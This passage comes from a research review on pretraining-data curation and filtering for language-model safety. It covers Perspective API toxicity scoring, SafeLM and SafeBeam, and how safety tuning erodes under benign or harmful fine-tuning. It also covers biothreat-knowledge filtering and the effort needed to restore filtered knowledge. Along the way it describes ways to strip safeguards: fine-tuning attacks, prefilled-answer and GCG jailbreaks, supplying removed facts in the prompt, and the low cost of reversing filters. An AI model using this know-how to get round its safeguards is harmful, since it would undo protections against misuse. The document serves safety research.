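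The scorer, Perspective API, is also a problem. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study it, reports that it systematically misses implicit hate speech, the kind ToxiGen concentrates on. A model could therefore score much better by producing fewer slurs, even if its outputs were still contemptuous. This could favor a model trained on 4chan, which presumably produces more slurs to begin with. Human grading of a few hundred outputs would help settle this.

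The original measurements will be impossible to repeat after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service for Perspective API. The API's scores have also changed between versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which a later version labelled 49% fewer of the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts as toxic.

It is hard to know what the 10% figure means for a large model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines when models form a simple internal representation of factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. In an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, these representations formed consistently once the paired names had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The 1-billion-parameter version needed about 4,000.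 These thresholds are counts rather than shares of the data, and they held at every stage of training examined.

If toxicity works like this, a large model may get enough toxic text from whatever a filter misses. Li and colleagues' best mixture contained about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan, which would be only 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token dataset. If the *share* of toxic text matters instead, as the idea of concepts competing for space suggests, filtering could still make a model harder to align at that scale. Merullo and colleagues looked only at facts, so their result makes the first possibility plausible but doesn't establish it.

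### Labelling toxic text

Developers can also keep toxic text and label it. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored passages with Perspective API and put labels before many of them. One version, MEDA, used a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and the other, INST, used a phrase, such as "This is a non-toxic post." When generating text with the trained model, the researchers put the non-toxic label before the prompt.

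They compared this with a filter that replaced toxic passages, about 4% of the data, with harmless ones. Across models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, filtering reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries by 17%, while INST reduced it by 61%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were about 20% and 70%. Most of the benefit disappeared without the label in the prompt, so this kind of pretraining does more to make a model easier to control than to make it safe by default. Anyone who can write the prompt can also use the toxic label to ask for abusive text.

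The same experiments give mixed evidence on whether filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity. When the researchers replaced the toxic passages, the filtered models did slightly better than unfiltered ones at detecting offensive text after seeing a few examples. In a separate comparison, they removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, and detection got 8% worse. Some of the harm that people attribute to removing toxic content may come from removing text of any kind.

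Li and colleagues tested both kinds of label. On ToxiGen, INST scored 18.99, close to the 16.25 that the 4chan model scored with weak steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, INST scored 30.09, hardly better than an ordinary clean model, while the steered 4chan model scored 20.09. The safety verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* are a newer form of labelling.

### Evidence from other experiments

There seems to be no direct replication of the 4chan experiment, successful or failed. The closest support comes from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, which compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. One was trained only on text rated safe. The others also received rewritten versions of harmful text and examples of refusals, starting at different points in pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the safe-only base model was the least safe, consistent with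 Maini and colleagues' findings on safe-only data. But the other models were explicitly taught how to behave, so the comparison can't show that exposure to harmful subjects made them safer. Probes also separated safe from harmful text best in the models that had learned from tagged harmful text since the start of pretraining. Without the tags, starting early improved this separation only slightly.

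Pretraining text can change what DPO does. Lu and colleagues found that DPO reduced refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts by 51 points when the last stretch of pretraining used ordinary web text, but by 36 points when it used a safety corpus. A single pass through that corpus, 219 million tokens, worked as well as repeating it. This benefit, though, came from including safety text.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) challenge the theory more strongly in *IF-GUIDE*. They estimated which training tokens contribute most to toxic output, then trained models to give those tokens a lower probability. The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than ordinarily trained models, and up to three times less toxic than models trained with methods such as DPO. The researchers report that their models had no internal direction for toxicity, yet adding standard alignment methods reduced toxicity further.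 Evidently, a model can respond well to later training without a clear concept of toxicity.

However, their method still trains the model on the toxic tokens, as things not to write, so it isn't filtering. When they instead removed the 10% of training examples that seemed to contribute most to toxicity, toxicity fell by no more than 10%. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), by contrast, reports that detoxifying the training text substantially reduced toxicity. It argues that this reduces the effort needed for later alignment, but makes the writing blander.

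Filtering can even make refusals easier to teach. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from pretraining data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. A model pretrained with individual medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in over-refusal. But a model pretrained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

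Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the work on toxicity. Their token filter leaves medical words unfamiliar to the model, so it can learn to refuse anything unfamiliar. But toxic sentences mostly use words that are familiar from harmless text, so the model has to detect toxicity from how the words combine. Refusing unfamiliar text is also imprecise. Probes on the filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train such a model to refuse one and discuss the other.

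## Are models with equal safety scores after fine-tuning equally safe?

Models with equal safety scores after fine-tuning aren't always equally safe. Maini and colleagues gave much the same safety tuning to a model pretrained on ordinary web text and one pretrained on curated text. Both then gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of harmful requests. After further training on school mathematics, the model pretrained on ordinary text gave harmful answers to 39% of harmful requests, and the model pretrained on curated text to 23%.

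### SafeLM's training data

The curated model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters. Maini and colleagues scored its pretraining text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, using two classifiers and keeping the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible. One candidate classifier overestimated harm, giving a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses for "potential radiation exposure".

Text that scored 0 stayed as it was. A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3, producing about 100 billion tokens of safer versions. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst text, which scored 4 or 5, supplied the subjects for dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request. The researchers then turned those dialogues into moral education articles.

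They also inserted a harmfulness tag, a marker for potentially unsafe content, at random points in harmful passages. A model trained this way predicts the tag as it would any other word, so a high probability for the tag works as a warning. SafeBeam, a method of decoding (choosing the words of an answer from the model's probabilities), uses that warning. At each step it keeps several candidate continuations, drops the half most likely to lead to the tag, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

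### From 44% to near zero and back

Maini and colleagues measured the ASR at three stages.

| | Base model | After safety tuning | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Curated data | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Curated data with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The mathematics training is benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data and has no safety aim. Developers routinely fine-tune models this way to adapt them to a task.

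Maini and colleagues measured the 11% base rate for their safety-pretrained model using SafeBeam decoding. With ordinary decoding, the curated data lowers the base rate only to 28.8%. So about half of the base model's improvement comes from the data and half from the decoding, and the split is similar after mathematics training.

This matters because SafeBeam helps only when someone runs it, and anyone who downloads the weights can use ordinary decoding instead. It is also unclear how much of SafeBeam's half depends on pretraining. When the researchers added tags only while fine-tuning a standard model, its ASR after mathematics training was about 30%, compared with about 8% for a model pretrained with tags. But the 8% model presumably also had the rewritten text and the refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the tags were added.

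Safety tuning lowered the standard model's ASR by 42.5 points and the curated model's by 28.1, so the curated model gained less when measured in points. These gains are rough because the base models were tested on completing the openings of harmful texts, while the tuned models were tested on answering harmful requests. Comparing the two models at the same stage avoids this problem. With ordinary decoding, the standard model's odds of a harmful response were 2.0 times the curated model's before safety tuning, 2.3 times after it, and 2.1 times after mathematics training.

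Curation therefore roughly halved the odds of a harmful answer at every stage, as one would expect if curation and fine-tuning work independently. The middle ratio is the least reliable because it depends on very few harmful answers: 16 and 7 per thousand requests (1.6% and 0.7%).

The same arithmetic weakens the researchers' conclusion that their safety-pretrained models are highly robust to benign fine-tuning, with only a marginal increase in ASR. That description is fair for the version with SafeBeam, where ASR rose by 8 points, but with the curated data alone it rose by 22 points. Mathematics training multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 39 for the standard model and by 42 for the curated one. The curated model ended up safer because it had less harmful behaviour to return to, and the curated data doesn't seem to have made the safety tuning last any longer.

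### Removing harmful text was not enough

Maini and colleagues pretrained models on progressively richer mixtures to find out which kinds of curated text helped. They tested each model after the mathematics training, using ordinary decoding.

| Pretraining text | ASR after mathematics training | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | |
| Safest text only (score 0) | 43.8% | +5.0 |
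| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral education added | 23.0% or 20.0% | −2.1 or −5.1 |

The researchers report 23.0% for the last mixture in their chart, which matches the result for curated data at the third stage, but they report 20.0% in their discussion. They also credit moral education with the largest gain, although its gain was the smallest whichever figure is used.

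More surprisingly, the model whose data was curated only by removing harmful text was less safe than the one trained with no curation at all. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But this model did see harmful requests and refusals during safety tuning. Perhaps it learned to refuse the requests without a firm grasp of what they had in common, so the habit was easy to lose. We would expect much the same result if rare concepts become entangled with others.

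Lower general ability does not obviously explain the 5-point difference in ASR. Across nine standard tests, the model trained on ordinary web text averaged 42.8%, the one trained on only the safest text averaged 42.7%, and the one trained on the full mixture averaged 42.9%. Chance might account for some of the difference, and the finding that keeping only the safest text is worse than *no* curation is based on this one comparison.

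It is easier to explain why removal might fail to help. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues built a world of invented drugs and effects, in which they could control every fact a model learned. They classed a sentence saying that a drug leads to heart failure as harmless, because a patient might reasonably ask about side effects. They classed a sentence as harmful only if it went in the reverse direction, starting from heart failure and naming a drug to cause it.

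Li and colleagues pretrained small models of 135 million parameters on different versions of this data. After safety tuning, every model refused direct harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on benign data and tested it again.

| Treatment of the pretraining data | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 43.2% |
| Harmful sentences rewritten with a warning | 62.0% |
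| All mention of dangerous effects removed | Near zero |
| Harmful sentences removed, safety verdicts added | 2.2% |

Removing the harmful sentences didn't remove the harmful ability, because the model could infer the reverse direction from the side effects it had learned. Removing every dangerous effect worked, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

Rewriting harmful text did worse than removing it here, the opposite of SafeLM's result. This is probably because the model can still learn from a warning which drug is dangerous, a deduction that is also easier in an invented world with only a few kinds of fact than it would be on the real web. Much of the harmful text in SafeLM's data was probably ugly or hateful rather than useful for poisoning someone, and rewriting may work better on that kind of text.

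Curation can also affect helpfulness, but Maini and colleagues make conflicting statements about this. In their introduction they report a modest loss of helpfulness through over-refusal, but in their results section they report no such loss on a sample of 300 requests from PHTest. In the abstract of the conference version, they mention only that performance on general tasks did not suffer, but a model can know the answer to a question and still refuse to give it. Li and colleagues saw SafeLM refuse ordinary requests, which fits the introduction better.

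### When to begin

If curated text helps, a developer also has to decide when in pretraining to introduce it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tests the timing with SafeLM's data. Each model trained on only the safest text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, and on the full mixture, including tags, for the rest.

After safety tuning, all the models had attack success rates of about 6% or less. The clearest differences appeared only after mathematics training, as with SafeLM.

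The first version of the study, from January 2026, concluded that switching to the full data mixture earlier was generally better. The latest version qualifies this, because the best time depended on the decoding method. After mathematics training, models using ordinary decoding were safest if the switch came 20% of the way through pretraining, while models using SafeBeam were safest if they had the full mixture from the start.

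The researchers tentatively suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn anything about safety beyond shallow rules of thumb, which would favour a later start. SafeBeam, in their account, relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which grows stronger the longer the model trains with tags.

The results from attacks with GCG's optimised strings don't fit this pattern neatly. Under SafeBeam, the models that switched at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the model with tags from the start. With ordinary decoding, the timing made no noticeable difference.

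Models that switched earlier also saw more refusals and rewritten text in total, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The researchers note that more of this text didn't consistently produce a safer model, which suggests that timing itself matters. Switching early had little effect on helpfulness. With normal decoding, models that switched earlier complied with ordinary requests slightly more often, but with SafeBeam they refused them slightly more often.

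### Why safety tuning wears off

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) may explain why training on school mathematics can make a model more willing to help with crimes. It proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that further training after fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, so the degree of compression measures how well the model has learned a dataset. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset $D_1$ and a small safety dataset $D_2$, and then trains briefly on something else. Its fit to both datasets gets worse, by amounts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor,

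$$\Delta_2\approx\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\Delta_1$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset. With 600 billion tokens of pretraining and, say, 60 million tokens of safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 10,000 times as much. Two springs joined end to end behave in a similar way. The same pull stretches a weak spring a long way and a stiff one hardly at all, and here the size of the dataset plays the part of stiffness.

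The derivation assumes that the model learns from all the data at once. In practice, developers train on safety data after pretraining, and this later training may well have more influence than the amount of data would imply. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

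In one set of experiments, researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers from the others. Training loss was lower when moving a later checkpoint back towards an earlier one than when moving an earlier one forwards. This held in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes very small (0.1719 against 0.1721). They call this tendency resistance.

They call the other half of elasticity "rebound". They fine-tuned two models, of 2 and 7 billion parameters, first on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, perhaps because the models were close to their pretraining behaviour.

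Rebound was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. If that trend continues, the largest models would lose their safety tuning fastest. But the sizes tested ranged only from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the pretraining amounts only from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

These experiments also used unsafe examples, which directly counteract safety tuning, so they don't show that harmless data has the same effect. SafeLM's results still fit the theory fairly well. After mathematics training, the ASR returned to 88% of its base rate for the standard model and 80% for the curated one, allowing for the difference between the tests. But a simpler explanation is that every example in the mathematics data is a question followed by a direct answer, so the model may just learn to answer any question.

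If elasticity is the right explanation, curation helps more than the scores after safety tuning suggest, because it changes the behaviour a model returns to. Ji and colleagues agree that cleaning the pretraining data makes a model's final behaviour easier to shape, but they don't consider it cost-effective. Elasticity might also explain why Tice and colleagues' alignment documents lost some of their effect during ordinary fine-tuning. The documents made up only about 1% of the training text, so they would only weakly resist later changes.

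### Later work on rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive an equation for how one small step of fine-tuning changes a model's safety. In its simplest form, at a single point in an answer, it amounts to

$$\Delta s\;\propto\;s(1-s)\,\big[-s\,c_{\text{safe}}+(1-s)\,c_{\text{harm}}+d\big]$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the answer will be safe. The number $c_{\text{safe}}$ measures how repetitive the safe answers are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible next word among safe answers, so it equals 1 if those answers always continue with the same word. The number $c_{\text{harm}}$ is the same sum for harmful answers. The driving force $d$ is positive if the new training data looks more like safe answers than harmful ones.

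Suppose the new data resembles neither, so $d$ is zero. If a model is safe 90% of the time, with $c_{\text{safe}}$ at 0.8 and $c_{\text{harm}}$ at 0.1, the bracket is −0.71 and the model becomes less safe. If its refusals are more varied and $c_{\text{safe}}$ is only 0.2, the bracket is −0.17, about a quarter the size. The factor $s(1-s)$ makes the ASR of a nearly perfect model change slowly at first. Measuring the change in log-odds removes this factor and leaves only the bracket.

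Huang and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on data of varying diversity. Consistent with this prediction, less diverse data led to a stronger rebound. A laboratory that teaches its model a single stock refusal may therefore get an excellent safety score that doesn't last.

Their equation differs from the spring theory in that it has no separate term for the pretraining data, and its rebound also works in reverse, pulling a strongly misaligned model back towards safety. It therefore predicts that a model moves away from either extreme, whatever it learned first. Curated pretraining could still matter by changing the model's internal structure, but the equation doesn't imply that a model tends to return to its base behaviour. The equation also assumes that training on one example affects others in roughly the same way throughout fine-tuning, which is more plausible for a short round than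 a long one.

Safety training can also still affect a model after its safe behaviour has faded. Huang and colleagues found that models that had lost their safe behaviour relearned it much faster than they had first learned it. They saw the same pattern in a task about positive and negative sentiment, so it doesn't seem to be specific to safety.

The choice of data for a benign test also matters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that training examples differ greatly in how much they cause a model to return to its old behaviour. A model that stays safe after training on mathematics might not stay safe after training on customer emails, so a test on one harmless dataset is weak evidence that a model is robust.

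### Three near-zero scores under harder tests

Li and colleagues compared three 1.7-billion-parameter models: SafeLM, an ordinary model with standard safety tuning, and a model trained with Safety Reflection Pretraining, their method of inserting safety verdicts into the training text. All three had near-zero attack success rates on direct harmful requests, so that test did not distinguish them.

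A small classifier produces each verdict, which applies to the passage just before it. An "Unsafe" verdict also includes the type of harm and a marker that ends the text. This trains the model to judge what it has just written and to stop if the verdict is "Unsafe". SafeLM's tags are placed at random points, sometimes before the harmful words, so they don't teach this.

The harder tests altered the prompt or supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. Safety tuning seems to change mainly the first few words of an answer, so a model that relies on opening with a refusal has little other protection when those words are supplied for it. The ordinary model and SafeLM both had high attack success rates on these tests, while the model with regular verdicts had the lowest rate on all of them.

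Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmful examples. The attack success rates of the ordinary model and SafeLM rose above 75%, and SafeLM's was still above 60% with SafeBeam. The reflection model's rate was 7%. This isn't a controlled comparison of pretraining methods, since SafeLM had different fine-tuning and far more pretraining text.

A better comparison used a model that learned to give verdicts only during fine-tuning. It caught 80% of unsafe answers, against 91% for a second model that had also practised in pretraining, though the second raised slightly more false alarms. Both stayed safe after benign fine-tuning. After harmful fine-tuning, the habit of giving verdicts faded quickly in the first model and lasted much better in the second. Practising in pretraining therefore had a benefit that neither direct requests nor the mathematics test revealed. This advantage may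 shrink in larger models, because the first model's ability to spot unsafe text improved rapidly with size.

Models can also get the same near-zero score by chance, even when their true ASRs differ. A model with a true ASR of 1% has about a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 300 requests, and a model with a true ASR of 0.1% would usually give none. Both could score zero even though the first gives harmful answers ten times as often. Testing with more requests would separate them, but no number of direct requests would show how either model behaves after further training.

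The reflection model's results also depend on who controls it. Li and colleagues assumed that a provider would mix a few of the original fine-tuning examples, perhaps 30, into any new training data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without both precautions, its ASR rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can require both. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model without these precautions, and someone doing so for a harmless purpose, such as building a better mathematics tutor, may not know they are needed.

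## What is left for fine-tuning once dangerous knowledge has been filtered out?

Fine-tuning still has to teach a model when to refuse, even if filtering has removed most of its dangerous knowledge. In the largest public experiment, filtered models did badly on questions about biological threats and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on related text. But they answered such questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

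### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of the curation described so far aimed to change a model's tendencies, such as writing abuse or agreeing to help with crimes. Filtering for dangerous knowledge aims to limit what the model can do. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI about its own filtering experiment, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. Refusal training instead leaves the knowledge in place and makes the model less willing to share it.

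A harmful answer usually takes both. Let $w$ be the share of harmful requests that a model tries to answer, and $k$ the share of those attempts that are accurate enough to help. If willingness and knowledge are independent, the ASR is

$$h=w\,k$$

Suppose a base model tries to answer 80% of harmful requests, and fine-tuning lowers this to 8%. Half of an unfiltered model's attempts are accurate, but only a tenth of a filtered model's are. If the user pastes in the missing information, nine-tenths of the filtered model's attempts are accurate. (All these numbers are invented.)

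| | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 40% | 4% | 36 |
| Filtered | 8% | 0.8% | 7.2 |
| Filtered, information supplied | 72% | 7.2% | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning removes nine-tenths of the harmful answers in every row. Filtering reduces the percentage-point gain from fine-tuning only when the user has to rely on the model's memory. The result also depends on the grader. If the grader counted every attempt as harmful, accurate or not, the harmful rate would fall from 80% to 8% in all three rows, and the filter would appear to have no effect.

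This distinction may also explain why removing harmful text worked badly for SafeLM and for the model trained without 4chan. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model sometimes needs to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, but only when the behaviour is a tendency. A model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge, but a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so removing that part can remove the fact. They call this speculation, though they also tested filtered models from the SafeLM project and found that these didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

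### Filtering out biological-threat knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages to limit computation. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, could then be used to identify which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

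They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without filtering, each on 550 billion tokens, so filtering didn't reduce the amount of training text. The strongest filter used no classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9.4% in the final stage. Using the classifier in the final stage lowered the 9.4% to 5.0%.

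Their main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for biological-threat knowledge. A model can score 46% on the original version by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, without seeing the choices together.

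On this second version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version, they showed less knowledge than the unfiltered model but more than models with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is later training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen subject and is meant to leave its processing of other text unchanged.

The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could still have effects that standard tests don't measure.

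The difference between the two safeguards was much clearer under further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the later safeguards withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, and SafeLM's safety tuning also wore off during harmless training. The Wikipedia training didn't change the filtered models' scores, because they had no earlier knowledge of the subject to return to.

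Adding false information worked less well than removing true information. The researchers had a language model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of pretraining. This often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

### When the prompt supplies the information

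To test whether filtered models could use information they had never learned, O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book questions. This is unsurprising because they could still read scientific English, and a filter that removed that ability would make them unfit for most other uses.

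Circuit breaking fills this gap because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to give the answer even when the prompt contained it. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also gave better protection against prompts that included 16 worked examples and against direct manipulation of the model's internal activity.

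Circuit breaking could therefore add almost nothing on tests where the filtered models already scored at chance, but it could provide nearly all the protection when the prompt supplied the information. Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked better than either alone because filtering lasted through further training and circuit breaking covered information in the prompt. The combination failed when the researchers used both attacks together, because fine-tuning wore away the circuit breaking and the abstract in the prompt then supplied what the filter had removed.

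How much this weakness matters depends on what the user already has. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right passage could often read it without a model's help. That is less reassuring when the model can search, combine many sources and explain them. The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the company could give trusted researchers a database of sensitive information and withhold it from everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes another way to serve both groups, which is to add separate modules for restricted subjects so that one training run gives the equivalent of many differently filtered models.

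None of these models had gone through instruction tuning, and circuit breaking isn't refusal training, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary safety fine-tuning would improve a filtered model. The nearest evidence is Rathi and Radford's finding that removing medical words made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, while removing whole medical documents made refusals less precise.

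### A reduction of a third, or of three points

Anthropic tested a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by "33% relative". Raw accuracy was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it, a difference of only 2.9 points.

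Both figures are correct. The test has four choices per question, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Chen and colleagues subtracted this from both scores and compared what was left:

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67$$

The filter left about two-thirds of the accuracy above chance. The third it removed is the share of headroom closed, as measured for safety gains, with chance accuracy (25%) as the best possible score. Dividing the 2.9-point drop by the full 33.7% would give a reduction of only 9%, because this ignores guessing.

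Subtracting chance is the better choice here, because a filter can't stop a model from guessing. If the model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is $k+(1-k)/4$. The two scores then correspond to knowing 11.6% of the answers without the filter and 7.7% with it.

This calculation also shows that Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model got at least half the standard WMDP-Bio questions right. Removing a third of so little knowledge may not make much practical difference, and it doesn't show whether the filter would remove a third of a much stronger model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the 33% reduction has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. They tried several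 thresholds for removing documents and highlight the result from one, which may make the filter look slightly more effective than it is.

The filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, prose or code. Results in mathematics were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. Each filtered model was compared with an unfiltered model trained on the same number of examples, as a fair comparison of fine-tuning would also require.

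A developer can't judge a filter only by how accurately it sorts a test set, and may have to pretrain a model to find out whether it works. A large model given written instructions sorted artificial test documents most accurately but was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. A small fine-tuned model did almost as well. But when the researchers used the small model first and the large one to check what it had flagged, the resulting filter slightly *increased* the pretrained model's harmful knowledge. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

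### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. A page about hydroponic farming might mention food poisoning in a single sentence, but a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page. Rathi and Radford's medical filter instead worked on individual tokens. One version kept the medical tokens in the model's input but didn't train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder.

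To compare precision, they trained models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed 3% to 50% of tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to about chance. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects didn't change.

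Token filtering needs a label for every word, which could easily take too much compute. The researchers labelled a small sample with an interpretability tool that breaks a large model's internal activity into recognisable features, many of them medical. They then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to predict those labels across the full dataset, using a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. Training the classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents worked nearly as well.

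The classifier still made mistakes, and a small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably. A developer can compensate by removing anything slightly suspicious, but this reduces the model's general ability somewhat. The approach worked better in larger models, which could learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text.

Rathi and Radford report that token filtering caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for their largest model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Restoring the knowledge would not necessarily take 7,000 times as much work.

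### Putting the knowledge back

The effort needed to restore filtered knowledge matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of these models can't monitor how people use them or force anyone to install a correction. Filtering with lasting effects is therefore more valuable for these models than refusals that a short round of training can remove.

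*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text it took to bring filtered models back to an unfiltered model's level. Its largest models had about a billion parameters and were trained on roughly 20 billion tokens.

| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
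| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Unlearning here means later training that disrupts the model's representation of medicine. Suppression during pretraining uses some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the researchers took a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The advantage over document filtering grew from 3-fold in their smallest model to 20-fold in their largest.

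In the new comparison, token filtering had a smaller advantage over document filtering than Rathi and Radford's results implied. In their 1.8-billion-parameter models, undoing token filtering took about nine times as much text as undoing document filtering. Token filtering's greater precision wasn't obvious in the new comparison either, since both kinds of filter raised loss on medical questions about three times as much as on biology questions.

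All these amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, probably mainly because the two studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as restored when it could predict the text of medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, and a model may pick up the articles' vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, and their models were nearly seven times larger. A claim that a filter resists a certain number of tokens therefore means little unless it specifies how recovery was tested.

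Even 305 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training run of that length costs about $50 if a suitable dataset already exists. It also reports that filtering worked selectively in protein models, but reversing it cost less than $80. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering can thus make misuse more expensive but not impossible, and Maiwald and colleagues recommend also controlling access to the data or the models.

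### What developers report about their own models

Developers often use both stages but publish little about what each achieves. EleutherAI notes that some developers, such as OpenAI in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), report filtering for safety, but that none had disclosed their method, how much text they removed or how filtering affected the model's abilities. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, had "substantial post-training" to align it with the company's written values. Anthropic thus gives the order of the stages but not how much each contributed to safety.

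The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters from the American company Reflection. Reflection filtered duplicates, sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining data, but these filters did not target dangerous knowledge. The company plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm. It therefore relied mostly on later training to keep Beam from giving harmful help.

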